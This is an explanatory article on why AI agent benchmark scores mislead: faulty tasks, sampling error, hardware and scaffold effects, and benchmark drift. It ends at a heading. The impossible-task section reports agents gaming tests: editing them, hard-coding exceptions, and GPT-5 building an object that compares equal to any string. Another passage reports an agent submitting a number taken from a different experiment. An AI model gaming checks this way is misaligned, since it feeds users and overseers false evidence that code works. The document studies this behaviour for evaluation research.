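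In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Excluding the tasks with faults raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

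The audit flagged both the pylint and the `nthroot_mod` tasks. The agent did not search the web or read the projects' histories, although Opus 4.7 might have learned about these tasks in training. Experts checked 11 of the agent's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 and fully confirmed only eight. The 25.7% is therefore better read as the share of tasks worth checking than as the share that are broken.

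### Making tasks impossible on purpose

If a task has no legitimate solution, every pass is suspicious. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used this idea in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents exploit tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to conflict with the instructions.

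Each task has two versions. In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong result. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to return "false" for 7. An agent can pass by adding an exception for 7. In the *conflicting* version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input, so an exception for one value is not enough.

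For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers then ran the altered tests on the human fix and on the unchanged code. They discarded a task if either passed, which happened with 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This left 349 tasks in each version. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those tasks have no standard solutions.

Unlike in ordinary SWE-bench, the agents could read and edit the tests. They could also submit several times and learn which tests had failed. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification.

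GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests on these conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. In one Django task, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 created a type of object that compares as equal to any string.

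These models are now old, and newer results depend heavily on the setup. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the LiveCodeBench tasks and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of the one-off versions, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6%, and no model passed a conflicting version.

For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with a test that contradicts the instructions. One asks for a function that recognises palindromes and ignores punctuation, but a test expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or made its code pass the contradictory one. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

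Sonnet 5.5 has a rate of 43% in one study and zero in the other. The studies used different tasks and instructions, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

### What a pass on an impossible task proves

The human fix fails the altered SWE-bench tests, so a model can't pass them just by repeating a fix it memorised or found online. A pass could still have several other explanations.

An Astropy task that *ImpossibleBench* gives as an example of an impossible task may be solvable. When a property called `prop` tried to read a missing attribute, `random_attr`, the error message wrongly said that `prop` was missing. The original test looks for `random_attr` in the message, and the altered version also looks for `prop`. *ImpossibleBench* presents these requirements as contradictory, but the test only searches for each name somewhere in the message, so a message that mentions both would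 pass. Such a message could be a reasonable fix, since it would tell the user what is missing and where the program tried to read it. Checking that the human fix and the unchanged code both fail does not rule out a solution like this.

The agent may also have misread the task. In a Django task about replacing two outdated setting names, the altered test gave the old name priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did the same and explained that this kept the program compatible with existing settings. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

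Ambiguous instructions may also lead agents to cheat. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a test failing if it contradicts the specification, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the agents' reasoning showed that they had recognised the contradiction. They apparently treated passing the tests as the more important instruction, and a developer given the same message might have done so too. Zhong and colleagues also found that GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with looser instructions but 1% with the strictest. Ambiguity can't explain all their results, however, because GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions.

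A pass rate on impossible tasks also doesn't measure how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are unearned. An agent that writes code to fit a test when no legitimate solution exists may solve the problem properly when one does. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as SWE-bench does, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written their code to handle a wider range of possible tests.

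Tasks that are unfair by accident, like the one from pylint, are harder to use as detectors, because a pass could come from memory, a lookup or a good guess. The pylint module that the tests import from also has a function named `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the project's naming style might choose `get_annotation` without having seen it. When GPT-5.2 passed the Django task that required `edit_only`, its reasoning was stronger evidence of exposure than the pass itself.

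## Score differences caused by chance, hardware and scaffold

Even with a fair task and a sound grader, the same agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two attempts soon differ in wording and then in what the agent does. The hardware and scaffold also affect the score, and any of these effects can be as large as the gap in scores between two leading models.

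### The error in a single score

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of an 80% score is 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 4.2 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5% for SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 88% for Terminal-Bench.

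The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error: which tasks the builders happened to include, and how lucky the model was on them. If an evaluator runs every task K times and averages the results, the squared standard error is

SE² = (V_tasks + V_attempts / K) / n.

V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and V_attempts measures how much the result of an attempt varies on a typical task. Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_attempts 1/6. Running each task twice reduces the squared error by a third and running it four times halves it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

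Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of the error that remains even when a model's answers never vary. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Running the test again would change nothing, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those 100 questions, but it matters for SWE-bench, which people usually use to judge how well a model fixes bugs in general.

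The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. In a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 projects, so the formula may understate the uncertainty in its scores.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, part of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails help to show which is better. If the models disagree on a share d of the tasks and their scores differ by g, the standard error of the gap is

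SE_gap = √((d − g²) / n).

For example, Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the same 642 tasks in two scaffolds, and it solved 96.0% in one and 97.7% in the other. The results differed on 23 tasks, and it solved 17 of those in the higher-scoring scaffold. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. The gap of 1.7 points has a paired standard error of 0.7 points. If the scores were treated as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error would be about 1.0 and the gap would not be statistically significant.

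Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models that score around 50% need a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and about 8 points if the evaluator uses it. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang also found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so readers who know only the published totals can use one model's standard error as a rough estimate.

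### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats a benchmark. They ran three open models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). They ran each of the 12 combinations on SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

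The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is larger than the gap to expect between two runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. Its median across the combinations was 1.5 points. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, also with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At this score, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, so about half of the squared standard error came from chance differences between runs. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.6 points.

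Models don't repeat themselves exactly even at temperature 0, where they should always choose the most likely token, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the combinations at temperature 0, the standard deviation was still between 1.0 and 1.8 points.

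Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being measured. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more stable.

An average score doesn't show how much results depend on the number of attempts. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Applying the pass@k formula to its average of 34.4% would predict 88% for at least one success in five attempts. This is far too high because the formula applies to one task at a time, and the model has almost no chance of solving some tasks, however often it tries.

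Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs an evaluator needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, each agent needs about

2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, this means nine runs per agent for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. These runs would establish which agent is better on the 500 tasks in the benchmark. They would not remove the error from the choice of tasks.

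### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

Repeated runs average out chance, but they can't correct for a setup that helps or hurts the agent every time. Anthropic ran the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) after its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing on its servers because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

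Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which is reserved for the container, and the kill limit, at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The company that hosts the leaderboard's containers lets them temporarily exceed their allocation.

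Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all, and kept the model, the tasks and everything else the same. The share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure errors fell with each increase in resources, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit.

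The score, however, changed by less than 2 points between strict enforcement and a limit of three times the recommended amount, and a change that small could easily be chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Going from three times the recommended amount to no limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Six points is about five of the 89 tasks, so the company must have run each task several times to be this sure.

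The extra points came from approaches that work only on a large machine. The task `bn-fit-modify` requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, which works under both tight and generous limits.

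A benchmark with tight resource limits rewards agents that use few resources, while one with generous limits rewards agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both abilities are worth testing, but a model that does best under one limit may not do best under the other. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, with the kill limit high enough to prevent accidental shutdowns but too low to raise scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the recommended amount.

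The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this.

The connection to the model can affect scores even more than memory does. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one many evaluators use. In Epoch AI's own tests, one provider did not receive the setting for how long an open OpenAI model should reason, so low, medium and high all gave the same performance.

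### Three models in three scaffolds

To test the effect of the scaffold, Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired version of the benchmark. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the difference in percentage points between the best and worst scaffold.

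| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, the 1.7 points between Pi and OpenCode. One significant result in six comparisons could be due to chance. Inkling's deficit in Pi is much too large to be explained that way. Pi and OpenCode also gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This mismatch crashed the grader in 13 attempts, but it doesn't explain Inkling's deficit because none of those attempts was by Inkling in Pi.

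Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in whether attempts passed by source. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Almost all of the remaining 65% is variation that these factors don't explain, including luck and the tendency of particular models to do well on particular tasks.

The 0.3% is an average effect, so the effect for a particular combination, such as Inkling and Pi, could be quite different. It also comes from a benchmark that these models have nearly mastered. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

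Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, included harder tasks and compared each change of scaffold with a rerun of the same agent. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same agent. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

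One of their comparisons shows the danger of relying on a single run. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on 445 easier tasks. In a second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some combinations did show larger effects. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, so a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another.

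### When the scaffold matters more

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In its benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, agents have to reproduce results from published research using the original code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks (94.9%) in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but only 20 (51.3%) in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 44 points, even with so few tasks.

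The transcripts suggest why. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 used an image-reading tool to get the answer from a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading a figure usually worked if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time if the agent had given up on the code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite broken code instead of repairing it. On tasks where some runs repaired the code and others rewrote it, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%.

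CORE-Agent also had faults that only some models overcame. On one task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 did not repair them, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 recreated the links and solved the task. Still, CORE-Agent was not worse than Claude Code for every model. Opus solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code.

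These findings help explain why the scaffold made so little difference in the other studies. Liu and Han found that a model edited almost the same files after a scaffold change as after a rerun, so it was probably solving the tasks in much the same way. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 worked differently, and often worse. A scaffold is likely to have a large effect if it leads the model to use a different method, cuts off its work or contains a fault that the model has to notice.

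The scaffold also limits what a leaderboard can establish about models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a coefficient that compares real differences with errors that could change the ranking:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance).

A reliability of 1 means that a ranking is free of error. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1, because the leaderboards tested models in so few scaffolds. A leaderboard can therefore help readers choose a product even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

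### How large a gap to believe

Suppose two models each score around 80% in a single run, with the same hardware and scaffold. The table shows how many percentage points apart their scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ignoring the pairing | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
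| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 731 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

A true gap of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large, or 5 points for a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han got about the same figure for their 445 tasks.

As a rule of thumb, Anthropic is sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This is because it found that moderate changes in resources produced a spread of almost 2 points, on top of 1 to 2 points of ordinary sampling error.

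That allowance for sampling error is too small for a single run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 3 points amount to fewer than three tasks. The rule also doesn't cover the 6-point difference between the strictest and most generous resource settings, or changes in the benchmark itself between two measurements. A lead above 3 points isn't necessarily real, because the rule is only a reason to doubt smaller leads. Even a smaller lead can be real if an evaluator has run both models many times on the same tasks in the same setup.

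Changing the scaffold can change a model's score by much more than 3 points. Epoch AI reports that it moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. The score of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code. If two companies each test their own model in their own scaffold, even a lead of 5 to 10 points is weak evidence that one model is better. It may still be good evidence about which combination of model and scaffold does better on those tasks.

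## Changes in the test over time

Charts of AI progress compare scores measured months or years apart. Drift can make these comparisons misleading, even if each score is an average of many runs. Similarly, when a bathroom scale slowly loses its zero, each reading looks normal, and the owner wrongly concludes that someone has gained weight.

Drift can raise or lower scores. New models look worse than they are when a task stops working, and they look better when a task is repaired, at least compared with older models that were tested on the broken version.

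### Websites that change or block agents

WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, includes a request to find a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024. No agent can do this now because those dates have passed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates.

Evaluators usually move the dates into the future, but in different ways. One team added eight months to the original dates, and many others don't explain what they did. The choice affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues replace the dates with a rule, such as starting a stay 20 days after the test.

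Evaluators also remove tasks that no longer work, and they disagree about which ones. *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536 tasks, *RMSWeb* (2026) 588, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) about 595 and *FocusMem* (2026) 598. All four present the results as WebVoyager scores.

*Back to Basics* reports that one agent solved 60.3% of all 643 tasks and 69.2% of the 536 tasks in the reduced set. Leaving out 107 tasks therefore raised its score by almost nine points. Some of the omitted tasks may still work, since the judge accepted the agent's answer on 17 of them. On Online-Mind2Web, a similar benchmark, removing 20 of 300 tasks raised the score by only 0.4 points, so readers can't use a standard correction to convert between full-set and reduced-set scores.

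*WebCanvas* (2024) rechecked 780 tasks from an earlier collection and found that 96 no longer applied.

Sites also change their pages and block automated visitors. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reports in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that Budget.com began to show CAPTCHAs and that speedtest.net removed the export feature that a task required. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet. For one of them, the grader looks for items at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable.

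Testing can itself make the test harder. *Back to Basics* reports that bot checks increased with the number of requests from one address. Its evaluators waited two minutes between attempts on the same site.

A frozen copy of the websites avoids these problems, but its scores aren't comparable with live ones. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) tested five models on an offline copy of WebVoyager, and they scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower than their developers had reported for the live version. Part of the drop comes from stricter grading, because the offline version also checks the site's database. A frozen copy also becomes less like the web people use over time.

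### Software, tasks and graders

Drift also affects tasks that run in a container. In CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of CORE-Bench v1.1, agents reproduce published research. For one task, the agent must report a value from a curve that a paper's code draws. Nadgir and colleagues found that the answer differs between Python 3.6, which the paper's original runs used, and Python 3.12 with newer libraries. An agent that installs current software and runs the code correctly can therefore fail. Another task required a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

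Repairs to a test also cause drift. After SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits from their containers, older copies of the containers, such as Cursor's, stayed in use, so two scores on the same SWE-bench tasks may not be comparable.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review. Only 61 tasks are therefore the same in versions 2.0 and 2.1. For two models tested on different versions, comparing scores on those 61 tasks would be fairer than comparing total scores, but each task would be worth 1.6 percentage points.

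OSWorld changed more. In July 2025, XLANG Lab finished dealing with about 300 reported problems. The lab says it mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores continuous. But even with the same instructions, a grader that accepts more correct answers raises scores. Epoch AI describes a broader revision that altered most of the instructions, and found that another 10% or so had changed since. The lab named the new version OSWorld-Verified, but people often still call it OSWorld, so a reader may not know which version a score refers to.

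A change in the harness can raise or lower a score even if the task list stays the same. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for agents, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified with Anthropic's revised harness, replacing an earlier figure of 79.6%. The 5.8-point difference does not measure progress in AI, because both scores belong to the same model.

#### Models that judge or play the user

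Some graders are language models, which a provider can update or withdraw. WebVoyager's official protocol uses GPT-4o as the judge, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* still followed it in September 2026. Keeping an old judge makes new scores easier to compare with earlier ones, but this is possible only while someone still serves the model. A replacement could shift scores considerably. Akkil and colleagues cite research in which automatic grading of WebVoyager disagreed with a human reviewer in 20% to 40% of cases.

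TAU-bench also uses a model to play the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can substantially affect the score. A better model might explain the customer's request more clearly, which would make the agent's job easier.

### The scaffold and the served model

Commercial scaffolds update often, and evaluators who use the default settings may not notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026:

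- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short. Performance on one evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

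These changes did not affect the API that developers use to access the models directly. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in late March could have seen a lower score than in February, while one who used an independent scaffold would have seen no change. The second problem would be hard to detect with any benchmark, because agents in a test are rarely idle for an hour. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

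An update can have a much larger effect. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on CORE-Bench v1.1 in two versions of Codex CLI and found that accuracy was about 40% higher in the older one. In the newer version, the model ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. Someone who updated Codex CLI between two tests could easily have concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse.

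The served model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs degraded several Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made the models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third affected how the servers chose the most likely tokens.

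The misrouting began on August 5 with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug could affect most of an attempt. If the bug affected 0.8% of the attempts in a benchmark and made them all fail, the score would fall by less than a point, too little to distinguish from chance. At 16% the effect could have been large, but only for tests run at that time. The effect also depended on where the evaluator bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

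Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

### METR's change of task suite

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR changed its tasks and its evaluation software at the same time, but it ran enough comparisons to separate the two effects. The new suite adds 73 tasks, removes 15 and updates 53. For 26 of the updated tasks, METR revised its estimate of how long a person needs. Such a revision can change a model's time horizon even if every attempt has the same outcome as before.

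The new version lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% (from 8.5 minutes to 3.6) and 35%. GPT-5's rose by 55% (from 138 minutes to 214), and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which are wide, but together the changes make progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

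METR was also moving from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran three models with both programs on both sets of tasks. The table shows the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
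| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Neither the new tasks nor the new software made much difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. The new tasks raised o3's horizon in both programs. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in the new software, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them, but on the new tasks the two programs gave similar results. METR concludes that the new software explains only a small part of the overall change in its estimates.

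The analysis of the results can also drift. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowers the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Rerunning the agents would not have revealed the mistake, because it affected only the curve fitted to their results.

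METR keeps both versions of its estimates online, with the underlying data and a dated list of changes, so readers can check which version a time horizon comes from. This is much harder to do with OSWorld.

### What saturation revealed in CORE-Bench

Builders often replace a benchmark once the best agents score close to 100%. Nadgir and colleagues studied CORE-Bench Hard instead of replacing it, and found that high scores had made its defects easier to see. Early agents often got stuck on incompatible software versions, so they seldom got far enough for a wrong answer key or a shortcut to matter. Then the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent based on Claude Code that scored near the maximum after a few grading errors were corrected by hand.

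The researchers searched the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to flag behaviour that matches written criteria. They looked for correct answers among the failed attempts, and for passes in which the agent had not reproduced the paper or had done the wrong calculation. They also checked whether the agent in any attempt could have read the answer from an existing file. People then reviewed every failed task and every task the tool had flagged.

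Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors. Seven were graded wrongly, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had the wrong answer in the key. Twenty tasks allowed a shortcut. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot and could guess the name from the order in which Matplotlib assigns colours. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 tasks had at least one defect.

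Researchers found another defect only because strong agents kept failing. The test's builders had run a paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. When several agents gave different answers without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that its results varied.

For version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, bringing the total to 39. Of the original tasks, 14 remain unedited. The new grader allows for rounding and, on some tasks, accepts more than one answer.

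The repairs did not separate the leading agents. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved every task, but that was only one more than several other agents solved, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The researchers also built a set of 19 tasks that includes other fields, such as physics and engineering, and the best agents again scored at or near 100%. This is some evidence that the agents' skill isn't limited to the original fields, although 19 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

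The study does not report the same agents' scores on CORE-Bench Hard and version 1.1, so it can't show whether the repair changed their ranking. Correcting the grader should raise scores and removing shortcuts should lower them, so an agent could have a similar total on both versions even if many individual results changed.

### Telling a changed test from a changed model

Evaluators can prevent some drift by pinning versions, which means fixing the exact release of every component and publishing the list. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the versions of the submitted work, the grader and the environment. The Claude Code and Codex CLI cases suggest also recording the scaffold's version and the reasoning setting. Evaluators can't pin live websites or commercial models, so the next best option is to record the date and the provider.

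Pinning also preserves defects, so maintainers sometimes have to change a benchmark anyway. If they have stored the agents' outputs, they can grade the same outputs with the old and new graders. Any difference in scores then comes from the grader, not from random variation between runs. This is easy with SWE-bench, where the output is a patch. For OSWorld, the maintainers would need to have saved the final state of each virtual machine. Regrading doesn't work if the instruction has changed, because the stored output was an attempt at a different task.

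Running reference solutions on a schedule is another check that doesn't involve a model. If a solution passed last month and fails today, the environment or the grader has changed. This catches broken packages and missing downloads early, but it doesn't detect when a task has become easier, for example because someone has published the answer online.

#### An example with an anchor model

An anchor is a model that an evaluator keeps fixed and retests whenever a new score has to be compared with an old one. Suppose an open model solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) in January and a new model solves 360 (72%) in July, an apparent gain of two points. The evaluator then reruns the January model with the same weights, scaffold and hardware, and it solves only 320 (64%).

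Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The anchor fell by six. Its weights haven't changed, so the test or its environment probably has:

drift = anchor in July − anchor in January = 64 − 70 = −6 points

gain = new model in July − anchor in July = 72 − 64 = 8 points.

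To find the cause, the evaluator runs the reference solutions, and 40 of them now fail because a package has changed. The anchor had solved 32 of the 40 affected tasks in January. It solved 318 of the other 460 in January and 320 in July, so that part of the test seems stable. The new model solves 360 of those 460, which is 8.7 percentage points more than the anchor solved in July.

The evaluator could also estimate what the new model would have scored in January by adding the six lost points to its 72%, which gives 78%. This estimate is less certain than the direct comparison in July because it combines the random error of three runs. Its standard deviation is √3 × 1.5, or about 2.6 points, not counting any error from assuming that both models lost the same amount.

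An anchor can also help detect a change in a commercial model. If that model's score on a pinned test falls while the anchor's stays the same, the likely cause is a change in the served model or the connection to it. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

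#### When an anchor misleads

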